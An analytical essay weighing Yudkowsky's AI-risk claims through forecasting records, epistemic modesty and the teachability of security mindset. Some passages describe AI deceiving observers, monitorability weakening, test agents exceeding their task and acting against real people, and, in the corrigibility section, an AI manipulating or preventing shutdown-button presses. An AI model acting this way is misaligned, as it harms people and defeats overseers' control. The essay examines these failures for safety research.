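Christiano argued that if the past 20 years had given Yudkowsky strong evidence for his way of thinking, Yudkowsky should be able to predict the future better than people who think differently. Christiano offered to make rival predictions on any questions Yudkowsky chose, or to choose the questions himself, and expected to do slightly better.

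A question is of little use unless the two sides disagree strongly about the answer. If the pessimists give an event a 90 per cent chance, their critics give it 80, and it happens, someone who started out undecided should be only about 53 per cent confident in the pessimists. If the forecasts were 80 and 20 per cent, that person should be 80 per cent confident. Yudkowsky's forecasting record is a separate dispute. Christiano complained that it is impossible to assess because many of Yudkowsky's predictions apply only at some later stage of AI.

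The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has shown how such a check can work. In May 2026 it published a description of how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. Its researchers then tracked the relevant properties while testing new models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI was judging its own forecast, but it had published the forecast first, so anyone can compare it with the later findings.

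Technical results that opponents accept, such as Snyder's proof, are a second way to avoid the circularity. Experiments can also help if both sides agree beforehand on what each outcome would mean. But a proof's conclusion holds only if its assumptions do, and the usual dispute is about whether a real superintelligence would satisfy them.

The third is an ideological Turing test, in which you try to pass as a believer in a view you reject. For example, Christiano might write a defence of item 23, on corrigibility, as if he agreed with it, and a real pessimist would write one too. Ten pessimists would then each guess which defence was the real pessimist's. If they could not tell the difference, about five would guess correctly, and the chance of nine or more doing so would be about 1 per cent.

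This test avoids circularity better than the others because the judges are the candidate's opponents and nobody has to agree on who is right. A critic who passed would almost certainly understand the difficulty, so his rejection of it would need another explanation. The test would be equally useful for people who believe in the difficulty. Christiano doubted that Yudkowsky could pass for someone who disagrees with him. But the test measures only understanding, so two people could both pass and still disagree about whether everyone will die.

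### Scoring three items

AI systems have changed enough since 2022 to allow some rough scoring. Items 31, 33 and 13 give three different results.

In item 31, Yudkowsky wrote that a strategically aware AI can choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, so they cannot rely on that behaviour to learn what it is like. This claim has held up well. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening. The 2025 experiment with a hidden objective is further evidence, since the one team that failed to find the objective was also the only one limited to questioning the model. Both results support the narrower claim that good behaviour under observation is not enough to show what a model is like, but neither shows that a model is plotting against its makers.

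Item 31 does little to distinguish Yudkowsky from his critics. Christiano agreed in 2022 that a sufficiently capable AI might behave well in training for many reasons, including a wish to preserve its influence. The item is a success for people who took deception seriously, including Christiano.

Item 33 has held up less well. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that AI does not think in the concepts people use, and that what goes on inside GPT-3 would very likely not translate well into thoughts people could understand. Yet AISI says one AI system typically monitors another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Reading that text would be pointless if a reader could learn nothing from it about what the system was going to do. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment is earlier evidence against the item, because its researchers found a pattern inside the network that corresponded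 to a familiar human concept.

Yudkowsky could reply that the text doesn't show the stranger processes that produce it. The weakening that AISI reports could also make him look more correct over time, if models stop planning in words that monitors can follow. But the item was too strong as he wrote it. It also separates the two sides better than item 31, because Christiano had called Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" about how alien AI would be and thought it plausible that AI would learn much of its thinking by predicting humans.

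Nobody can yet score item 13, which covers problems that would not appear until AI was dangerous. Some serious problems have appeared early. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in a test of hacking ability went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. It was one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them.

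Christiano's side can cite this as a case of people learning from a failure they survived, but we can't infer from it how many problems are left. Yudkowsky allowed that researchers might deliberately produce the later problems in a laboratory. They would have to foresee every dangerous one, reproduce it in the right form and find a solution that still worked on the real system. If there were ten such problems, and researchers independently had a 90 per cent chance of success on each, they would have about a 35 per cent chance of solving all ten. With a 99 per cent chance on each, that would rise to about 90 per cent. Nobody knows how many late problems there are or which of these figures is closer to the truth.

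## Modesty, self-trust and the charge of arrogance

People have called Yudkowsky arrogant for years, and his claim that humanity has only one person able to do an essential job is likely to draw the same criticism. In 2017 he published a book on when to trust your own judgment over that of experts. The blogger Scott Alexander described it in *Book Review* (2017) as, among other things, "a self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance".

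The complaint is sometimes about tone. Yudkowsky wrote in the list that anyone who thought he was asking for perfect alignment had "failed at reading comprehension", and that most organisations had no plan because he hadn't personally yelled at them. Other times the complaint is that he vouches for his own competence, since in item 41 he judges other researchers by whether they are his peers, or that he is more confident than his evidence allows.

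Only the complaint about Yudkowsky's confidence bears on whether his claims are true. A rude tone may drive away people who could help, but it doesn't make an argument wrong. Self-certification provides almost no evidence of competence, because incompetent people can do it too. Christiano mostly complained about confidence. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agreed that it is hard to understand a network's internals and that many people are too optimistic about it. He wrote that he might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had made his claims about it with moderate confidence.

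Yudkowsky thinks the charge of arrogance is largely about status. In *Hero Licensing* (2017), he imagines a conversation between himself in 2010 and two critics. Pat Modesto knows the world of Harry Potter fan fiction well and is outraged that a newcomer hopes to write its most popular story, but thinks he might well contribute to AI alignment. Maude Stevens, who takes AI more seriously, thinks the fan fiction is the easier of the two goals. Yudkowsky thinks each critic is protecting the hierarchy they care about from someone who has not earned a place in it.

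This may explain why some people object, but a critic who resents an outsider can still be right about the evidence. Gregory Lewis, who has criticised the same communities for arrogance, objected to people who were very confident and understood the subject badly. He said explicitly that his complaint was not about showing respect for social status.

### The case for splitting the difference

Modest epistemology is the view that you should seldom trust your own judgment over that of experts or equally informed people. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for a strong version, in which your own conviction counts for no more than that of one epistemic peer, someone equally good at judging the question.

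In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they share all their reasons, Adam is still 80 per cent confident that it is, and Beatrice 40 per cent. An outsider who knew only these figures would have no reason to favour either of them and should settle on about 60. Lewis argued that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since they also know that they are peers. If Adam cited the shape of the leaves as a further reason to favour his own view, he would be counting it twice, because he already considered it when he arrived at 80 per cent.

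The philosopher David Christensen gives a more familiar example. You and a friend each work out in your heads each person's share of a dinner bill. You get $43 and she gets $45, and the two of you have been equally reliable in the past. It seems wrong to stay confident in $43 merely because it was your answer.

The philosopher Adam Elga argues against favouring your own opinion. Suppose you and a friend who is equally good at it judge 100 close horse races, and whenever you disagree, you assume you are more likely to be right. By the end you would think you had the better record, without having checked any of the results.

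Elga also explained why this advice settles fewer disputes than it seems to. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so neither regards the other as equally reliable on the subject. Yudkowsky and Christiano likewise disagree about how suddenly AI will improve, how alien it will be and what evolution can tell us about training, so each can reasonably doubt that the other is his peer even before considering the chance of catastrophe.

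Thomas Kelly thinks the equal-weight view ignores the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 20 per cent chance of something. One person reads it correctly and says 20, while a peer misreads it and says 80. If they split the difference, they both end up at 50, even though only one of them reasoned well. Kelly would count both their opinions and the original evidence, so the person who read it correctly should move less. If two people both misread the same evidence and say 70 and 90, agreeing on 80 does not make their view reasonable.

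Kelly's advice is hard to apply because someone who has misread the evidence usually thinks she has read it correctly. But the advice does explain why reading Yudkowsky's and Christiano's arguments is more useful than collecting their probability estimates.

Modesty also has a limit. As Daoust notes, many philosophers hold that you have to regard your own standards of reasoning as among the best available, because if you thought other standards were better, you should adopt them. So the fact that Yudkowsky, like his critics, trusts his own standards does not by itself make him irrational.

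### What modesty does to a group

If everybody deferred to others, nobody would discover anything. Lewis dealt with this by having people keep two estimates, one based on their own judgement and one that also takes other people's views into account. If Adam thinks a tree is 80 per cent likely to be an oak and Beatrice thinks 40 per cent, Adam's second estimate might be 60 per cent. He should usually tell other people the first, because someone who averaged his 60 with Beatrice's 40 would give her judgement three times the weight of his.

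A commenter under *In defence of epistemic modesty* described simulations of a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. People guess in turn, and each announces a mixture of their own impression and the average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the right answer. If everyone after the first person counts the average and their own impression equally, a crowd of 100 is about as accurate as 42 people guessing independently.

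This matters for the generation test because finding difficulties depends even more on independent attempts. A newcomer who takes the list as settled will probably not look for what it leaves out. Lewis saw this danger in the communities around Yudkowsky, which preached self-trust but deferred to a few "thought leaders". They ended up with one overconfident view when they might have had dozens of competing ones.

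### When an individual can expect to beat the experts

Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes the 2017 book as being about when you can rationally act as if you know better than civilisation's leading experts. Yudkowsky's answer depends on incentives. If traders could tell that Microsoft's shares were going to rise by 5 per cent, they would buy them until the price had risen, so an amateur should not expect to beat the market. But the people who run a central bank do not lose their bonuses when the economy does badly, and nobody can make money by correcting their policy, so their mistakes can last for years even when outsiders can see them.

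Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan was making a mistake, siding with a group of economists who had argued this for some time. He compared choosing a side to picking the likely winner among four runners in a 50-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning the race. He thought most people could use years of their own work to improve on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, and that anyone who claimed to have done so more than ten times was a crackpot.

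By this standard, Yudkowsky's claim to have found the main difficulties of alignment early is not outlandish. In *Hero Licensing*, even Pat concedes that an outsider could contribute to a field where hardly anybody was working in 2010. Universities and funders lost nothing by neglecting it. But by 2022 many more people were working on alignment, and his best critics had spent years on it. Neglect can explain why he saw the problem before most academics did, but it is a poor reason to prefer his judgment to Christiano's.

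Lewis's general reply to such arguments was "How are you better?" Showing that experts are biased is not enough, since an amateur may share the bias and lack their knowledge. He had looked at people with a reputation for being correct contrarians, and thought their bold claims were right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. He compared them to venture capitalists, whose few successes pay for many failures. When someone like this disputes a consensus, that is a reason to be less sure of the consensus, but not enough reason to adopt the contrarian's view.

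Yudkowsky answered that the argument for modesty proves too much. Most people believe in God, so a modest atheist ought to become a believer, or at least move a long way towards belief. Lewis accepted part of this and put the chance that God exists at about 10 per cent. He discounted the majority because most believers did not reach their belief independently, and gave more weight to groups he thought better informed. But choosing which groups to count, and by how much, takes a good deal of one's own judgment.

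Yudkowsky's other objection is to classifying yourself too broadly. Suppose that people are dreaming a third of the time when they believe they are awake. If you may consider only that you believe you are awake, you should think there is a one-in-three chance you are dreaming now. But you know much more than that about your present experience. Similarly, he thinks a person who has studied and practised good reasoning should not have to treat himself as just another person who believes he reasons well.

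He is right that you should use all your evidence. But Lewis's question remains, because the practice has to have worked. Readers also disagreed about how many people hold the view Yudkowsky was attacking. A commenter under *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* agreed with him but found the point fairly obvious, and had never met anyone who held the extreme form of modesty. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor, in a post also titled *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), was not convinced that modesty is generally harmful, but thought the book gave clues to where it does important harm.

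### Asking to see a licence

*Hero Licensing* discusses a real work of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky began in 2010 and which became the most reviewed Harry Potter story on the largest fan-fiction site. In the dialogue, his younger self gives success on this scale a 10 per cent chance. Another character, Pat, starts with 500,000 stories, dismisses 99 per cent of them as bad or uninspired, and generously places Yudkowsky among the best 500. After allowing for other sites, Pat puts the chance at one in 1,000.

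Pat then asks what Yudkowsky has already written to justify his estimate. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license", meaning that he must prove he has the standing to do something before he may try it. He thinks this is a mistake because almost nobody who does something new could meet the demand. It also makes people think about themselves instead of the work, and people find it harder to abandon a project they have publicly defended.

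This is a good argument for letting people try. Someone who writes a bad fan-fiction story loses some evenings. But asking for credentials before believing someone is different from asking for them before letting them start. In his list, Yudkowsky asks readers to accept that everyone will probably die and that almost nobody in the field can do the essential work. People may change careers or move money because of it, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence first.

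Yudkowsky thinks practice at making forecasts can provide some evidence of how far to trust one's own judgment. He placed bets when he could and put numbers on everyday uncertainties, such as whether some strange notes on his refrigerator concerned a computer game. In one exercise he gave ranges for ten unknown quantities, each of which he was 90 per cent sure contained the true value. Exactly one range missed, as a well-calibrated person should expect. But ten questions are a small sample. In about 38 per cent of such tests, someone whose ranges contained the truth only 80 per cent of the time would still miss no more than once.

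The fan fiction looks like better evidence. If one person gives an event a 10 per cent chance, another gives it 0.1 per cent, and it happens, the outcome favours the first person's estimate by 100 to one. But Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, after the story had succeeded, and he acknowledges in it that he would worry about hindsight bias. He also chose the example knowing how it had turned out. A written forecast from 2010, along with his forecasts for projects that failed, would have been much more persuasive.

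### Combining 99 per cent with 20 per cent

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, or odds of 99 to 1, and another puts it at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Some researchers' actual estimates differ by about this much.

People who combine forecasts often average the logarithms of the odds. For two forecasts with equal weights, this means multiplying the odds and taking the square root. Multiplying 99 by ¼ gives 24.75, whose square root is about 5, so the combined odds are about 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. Yudkowsky used the same method on himself in *Hero Licensing*, where he settled on 9 to 1 as the middle of 20 to 1 and 4 to 1.

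The result depends heavily on the weights, and on the method:

| Share of the weight given to the 99 per cent forecast | Averaging log odds | Averaging the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 53% | 40% |
| One half | 83% | 60% |
| Three quarters | 96% | 79% |

Averaging log odds gives extreme forecasts a lot of influence. If the first person said 99.9 per cent instead of 99, the equal-weight result would rise from 83 to 94 per cent, while the plain average would hardly move. That rise is appropriate if she has ten times as much reason for confidence, but a serious error if she is just more emphatic. For Adam and Beatrice, the choice of method barely matters, since averaging log odds gives 62 per cent and the plain average gives 60.

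No simple way of averaging people's estimates is always right. Lewis mentioned a puzzle in which two people each see a different one of two tossed coins, and both coins are heads. Each reports a 50 per cent chance that both are heads. Either would have reported zero after seeing tails, so once they hear each other's estimates, both should be certain that the coins are both heads, yet the average of their estimates is still 50 per cent. In the AI case, too, the right answer depends on whether the two people have different evidence or have read the same arguments differently.

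Averaging turns the disagreement about catastrophe into one about how much weight to give each person's estimate. That depends on how competent each person is, which averaging can't settle. Someone who accepts item 41 will give Yudkowsky nearly all the weight and end up close to 99 per cent, while someone who thinks he mistakes vivid arguments for strong ones will end up nearer 20.

Yudkowsky has described learning from experience how much weight to give a colleague's judgment. He spent a couple of months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to try improvising a session. The script failed miserably. Salamon had heard his reasons and still disagreed, so he concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became much more reluctant to overrule her. He noted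 that a stranger going by reputation would have backed him. In alignment, nobody can run a test like that to see who was right, so people have looked to his forecasts about other things.

### The forecasting record

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to out-predict his critics, but thought Yudkowsky would already have lost many such contests if he had been making concrete predictions over the previous ten years. Christiano added that Yudkowsky had not shown his understanding in other ways, such as by completing a difficult technical project, so his intuitions needed support from forecasts or careful arguments.

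One of Christiano's examples was that Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. By Yudkowsky's own account, he bet $25 at even odds after experiments had ruled out 90 per cent of the range in which the particle could be. If every part of the range was equally likely, someone who began 90 per cent sure that the particle existed should by then have been only about 47 per cent sure, so the bet was not foolish from that starting point. His mistake was to trust theoretical physicists too little, and he said that he trusted them more afterwards.

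Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made a longer case in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), on the same day that Christiano replied to the list. He thought people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. He described six cases and acknowledged that he had cherry-picked them.

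Two of the forecasts have clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team also announced Flare, a programming language that it expected to solve problems no other language realistically could.

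The third case is a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team using a few deep insights to build "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then rewrite its own program. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Hanson thought computing power and the content an AI has to learn mattered much more than Yudkowsky did. Garfinkel thought AI had since developed more as Hanson's arguments suggested.

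The remaining cases in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* are more debatable. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps, although Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at only around 50 per cent then. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had relied too much on theorems about rational choice to predict how AI would behave, and had never publicly reckoned with his mixed record as a forecaster.

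Another alignment researcher replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who does pioneering work. On this view, most people have no comparable list of failures because they never made big claims, often since they lacked the early insights. Penalising bold forecasts favours people who say little or repeat the average opinion. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and thought readers should allow for this, but would still defer more to the general direction of his views than to almost anyone else's.

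Garfinkel answered that an innovative thinker can be a poor source of probability estimates. The first person to take a theory seriously may have done so before the evidence justified it, or may have become attached to the idea. Most people in the debate already take the risk seriously, so they now need to know whether it is 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

In later comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky. In hindsight, he would have explained how he chose the cases and might have left out the one on rational choice. But he stood by the nanotechnology example, which some readers had compared to a silly high-school essay. He pointed out that few 20-year-olds decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it.

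The two sides are closer than they sound, since both think that Yudkowsky had important ideas and is overconfident. If a reader corrects for the overconfidence by halving the logarithm of Yudkowsky's odds, 99 per cent becomes 91 per cent. Averaging the log odds equally with those for 20 per cent then gives 61 per cent, compared with 83 per cent without the correction. This is a larger difference than most people would guess, and nobody knows how large the correction should be.

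### How the forecasts have fared since 2022

The idea that a small team in a basement could build powerful AI looks less plausible than it did when Garfinkel wrote. At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems come from a few large companies, which train them in enormous data centres on huge amounts of data. No AI has multiplied the world's output in a week. Yudkowsky could still be right about a sudden jump at a later stage, but he was wrong about the kind of project that would bring AI this far.

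Christiano expected AI to become useful for research, including alignment research, before it became catastrophically dangerous. So far that has held up well, as AI systems now write much of their own developers' code and solve open problems in mathematics. Yudkowsky did not deny in his list that weaker systems would be useful, but he had expected progress to be less gradual than it has been.

Yudkowsky did better on the speed of progress in mathematics. Before the list appeared, he and Christiano had each estimated the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. Neither man had thought it likely, so this is a modest success. If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as 16, someone who initially thought each man equally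 likely to be right should be about 67 per cent confident in Yudkowsky after this one result.

The list, which MIRI hosts, mentions an earlier success for Yudkowsky. Critics had told him that even a superintelligence might not be able to work out how proteins fold without planet-sized computers, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a system far short of superintelligence, did much of this. The list's own forecasts have a mixed record, with item 31 on deception holding up better than item 33 on alien thoughts.

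These results are a reason to listen when Yudkowsky says that AI will be able to do something, and to doubt him when he is nearly certain how events will unfold. They count more against the 99 per cent than against item 41, because none of these forecasts tested whether he could find a flaw that other people had missed. A person could be the best in the world at spotting how a plan might fail and still be bad at estimating how often such plans fail.

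## Whether finding problems can be taught

If Yudkowsky is unusually good at seeing how plans fail, the field would gain most by learning how he does it. In item 39 of the list, which MIRI hosts, he wrote of this ability, "I do not know how to train it into others". Readers often take this as the much stronger claim that nobody can learn it, which he did not make. Someone else may be able to teach it, just as foreigners can learn Finnish from a teacher even if a given native speaker has no idea how to teach the language.

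His failure is still some evidence that the skill is hard to teach. He says he tried very hard to replace himself, and if the skill were easy to teach, even a poor teacher would probably have had some success. But much of his teaching was in writing, which may be a bad way to pass on this kind of skill.

### What the ability might consist of

Yudkowsky suggested three components: security mindset, refusing to play out scripts, and coping with a chaotic field. Some are probably easier to teach than others.

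The script, from item 37, is that optimistic newcomers learn caution only by failing. His example is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence, whose organisers thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. A teacher can easily teach this kind of history, but it is harder to get students to apply it to their own favourite project.

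Yudkowsky seems to use "chaos" to mean the puzzles he calls "pre-paradigmatic" in item 3, where nobody has settled the questions or the methods and no authority can mark the answers. He thought scientific education leaves most people unprepared to work on them. A course is an awkward place to learn how, because a teacher sets the questions and marks the answers.

People have tried harder to teach security mindset than any other component. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes a toy ant farm that came with a card to send off for the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone would post ants, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them live to any address he wrote on the card. He thinks engineers concentrate on making things work, while security people can't help noticing how to make them fail. He speculates that this mindset is far harder to teach than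 technical knowledge such as cryptography, though he also says anyone can practise it by looking at the world as an attacker would.

### Hiding a password file and doing without one

Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* divides the skill in two. Coral, a fictional security professional, explains that many good programmers have "ordinary paranoia", meaning they imagine attacks and block them. Fewer have the deeper habit of looking for the assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesigning the system to need fewer of them.

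Her example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it as well. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and the thief can look for the key. Hiding seven keys in seven places hardly helps, since a thief who can read the whole disk will get all of them.

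The deeper solution is to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file can't log in by typing the hashes, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

An ordinary paranoid might respond to the lie detector in item 27 by adding a second detector, and then a third. Someone with the deeper habit would look for a training method that is safe even if the network can hide its thoughts. Never penalising the network for being flagged would be a start, although developers would still have to decide how to respond to a flag.

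The forum page *security mindset* recommends arguments with few assumptions, each very certain, and notes that building such arguments takes a different mindset from finding flaws. Fewer assumptions are better because each one added is another that could be false. Ten independent assumptions that are each 95 per cent likely to be true have only a 60 per cent chance of all being true, while three at 99 per cent have a 97 per cent chance.

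Amber keeps objecting that the hash is just a cleverer idea than hers, and Coral concedes that the boundary between ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill may be fuzzy. This matters for teaching because practice at ordinary paranoia should eventually lead to the deeper skill if the two differ only in degree, but if they are separate, a student could become very good at inventing attacks without learning the deeper skill. Coral thinks talent "vastly benefits from training and practice", but she also thinks many people may never manage the deeper kind of thinking.

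The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is more pessimistic and contains an early version of the generation test. Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods. Its head, Mr. Topaz, is not worried about fraud because he assumes nobody will program the drones to give money away. Coral replies that people who don't show even ordinary paranoia "without external prompting" cannot do security. She thinks the talent is separate from general intelligence, and mocks the idea of giving it to Topaz by talking to him.

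Much of her evidence is how much software is insecure. Many websites reject a long phrase that is hard to guess but accept "Password1!" because it has a capital, a digit and a punctuation mark. But a programmer might choose that rule because it is easy to code and protects him from blame. That would be evidence of poor incentives more than of missing talent.

Coral makes a better point about odds. If her advice multiplied Topaz's odds of success by five, from one in a million, he would still have only one chance in 200,000. The same fivefold increase would raise a project's chance of success from 15 per cent to 47 per cent. If training works like this, it could look useless in an average group but still be very valuable to people who were already nearly competent.

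### What courses have achieved

Schneier was writing about an undergraduate course at the University of Washington, where Tadayoshi Kohno had students post security reviews of everyday things such as traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and dormitory locks. One student, who had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, worked out how a thief could do the same. The students were generating problems from a weak cue, because they knew they were supposed to find weaknesses but nobody told them where to look.

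Other teachers have adopted similar exercises. In Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset*, students earn credit for posting two observations during the term. The University of Washington's *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules* include a science-fiction assignment, and *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education* describes one class's experience with this kind of assignment. Coral mentions an exam that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, so that students had to find a way to cheat. A teacher's account of a class cannot show how much the students improved, though these exercises sound like good practice.

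*Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students* (Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues, 2017) tested students before and after two hours of basic game theory and found a statistically significant improvement in how well they anticipated other people's strategic actions. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists technological capabilities and unconventional perspectives as other parts of thinking like an attacker. It says that strategic thinking is relatively easy to teach and gives it most of a chapter, but touches on unconventional perspectives only in places. Noticing that a company will post ants to a stranger seems to depend more on an unconventional perspective than on game theory.

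In *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to item 41. In a software engineering course at Purdue University, student teams build a system and then analyse the threats to it. They learn STRIDE, a Microsoft framework that sorts threats into six types, such as pretending to be another user. STRIDE covers components one at a time, so it tends to miss dangers that arise only when components interact. In autumn 2023 the instructor added a lecture on systems thinking. Joshi and colleagues scored five projects from that term and five from each of two earlier terms on a scale from 0 to 3. The average score for systems thinking was 1.65 and 1.45 in the two earlier terms, and 2.55 in the term with the lecture.

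This is a large difference, but the instructor had also changed the assignment. The new version asked teams to describe a risk arising from the interaction of several components, which is a strong cue. It then asked whether they had found this risk during their STRIDE analysis or "only just now". This is almost exactly the distinction between finding a problem without a cue and with one, but the scoring did not separate the two. The 2023 teams scored 2.40 on seeing the system from different points of view, the same as the 2021 teams, and this is probably the closest measure to Schneier's mindset.

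Very short training can also help. In *Think First, Verify Always* (2025), people given three minutes of training in handling AI-related threats scored nearly 8 percentage points higher than a control group. The effect was 0.52 standard deviations, so the average trained person did better than about 70 per cent of the untrained ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered the same kind of threat as the training.

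More elaborate training does not always teach more. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 144 students did either an existing training exercise for security analysts or a redesigned version. The redesigned version took less time and students liked it better, but both groups learned about the same amount. The review also criticises researchers for usually evaluating such training outside the job it is meant to change.

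Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach investigative thinking that would stay useful when an analyst's tools changed. In *Toss If Perishable*, they observed 25 trainees over 20 hours, looking for what helped or hindered them. Their observations may help someone design a better course, but the study did not estimate how much the trainees improved.

None of these studies shows transfer to a new domain, and nobody has shown that learning to find faults in software makes a person better at finding them in an alignment proposal. Such transfer is plausible because the two tasks are similar, but they differ in that a security student can usually run an attack and see whether it works.

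### Knowledge that passes through contact

Some skills may be teachable but very hard to teach in writing. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance by turning towards the side on which they are falling, but few could explain this, and memorising the rule does not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi thought that an apprentice who works alongside a master can pick up rules that the master does not know he is following.

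In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The design was in print, but Collins found that no team had got one working from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one. Talking to someone who had only read about the laser did not help.

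Part of the reason was that one electrical lead had to be short. At first nobody realised that its length mattered, so nobody wrote it down. But visitors who copied the layout they had seen in a working laboratory made their own leads short too, and so learned something important without either side noticing.

If finding lethal difficulties is like this, the failure of Yudkowsky's essays to produce successors is weak evidence about whether the skill can be taught. His colleagues at MIRI are a better test, since they worked with him for years. But a laser either fires or doesn't, so a visitor can soon tell whether she has learned enough. A researcher who works beside a pessimist might learn to find flaws or might only become pessimistic, and both of them would have trouble telling which had happened.

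Harriet Zuckerman, another sociologist, studied American Nobel laureates in science and reported in *Scientific Elite* (1977) that 48 of 92 had worked under older laureates as students or junior colleagues. Many of those she interviewed said they had learned standards and ways of thinking, more than facts, from these masters, which fits Polanyi's account well.

But masters choose their pupils, and ambitious pupils look for the best masters. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 young scientists are exceptionally able, that each of these has a one-in-five chance of a Nobel Prize whoever trains them, and that the others have no chance. If laureates take 50 pupils and 25 of these are among the able ones, the laureates will train about five of the ten eventual winners. Their pupils would be 19 times as likely to win as the other 950 scientists, even if the laureates had taught them nothing.

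### What MIRI learned from failing

MIRI's work on corrigibility may have produced a less welcome kind of tacit knowledge. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes through a series of failed attempts to describe an AI that follows instructions until somebody presses a button, then shuts down cleanly, and never tries to control whether anyone presses it.

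A programmer's first idea might be to write code that changes the AI's goal from following instructions to shutting down when someone presses the button. Until then, the AI cares only about following instructions, which it cannot do once it has shut down, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button or to delete the code.

The next idea is to combine both goals into one, which scores an outcome by how well the AI followed instructions if nobody pressed the button, and by how cleanly it shut down if somebody did. The AI then has no reason to delete the code. But if it expects to score 6 for following instructions and 9 for shutting down, it can gain 3 points by frightening the user into pressing the button. If the scores were reversed, it would try to stop her from pressing it.

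So the programmer adjusts the scales until both outcomes are worth 6. This works until there is a setback. If the AI's expected score for following instructions drops to 4, it again has an incentive to get someone to press the button.

Another clever idea turns out to be equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI could plan to terrify the user into pressing it after every setback. Since the AI thinks a press is impossible, it would conclude that setbacks are impossible under this plan, which gives it a reason to adopt the plan.

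MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody came up with a really good idea. According to the account, though, many approaches remain untried because the world has put far more effort into string theory than into this problem. MIRI also found the problem hard to explain. Some people saw the simple puzzles and concluded that MIRI expected AI itself to be simple and mathematical.

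The forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes from memory a sentence in an earlier draft of this material, which attributed MIRI's particularly strong confidence that the problem is hard to the technical intuitions it gained from this process. The post's writer thinks the sentence should probably have been in the book, but also that people are basically right to be wary of so much confidence unless somebody explains it.

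If the recollection is accurate, MIRI's confidence came partly from an experience that most of its readers have not had. A mathematician who has watched twenty approaches fail may sense that the twenty-first will fail too, before she can say why. But a group can also fail for years because its members all pose the question the same way. Collins's laser builders could prove they had tacit knowledge by building a working laser, whereas MIRI's knowledge is mostly that something does not work. Christiano thought MIRI's failure was weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. Readers can at least repeat part of the experience by inventing a proposal and trying to break it, and Snyder's proof about shutdown shows that some of this knowledge can be written down.

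### Drills

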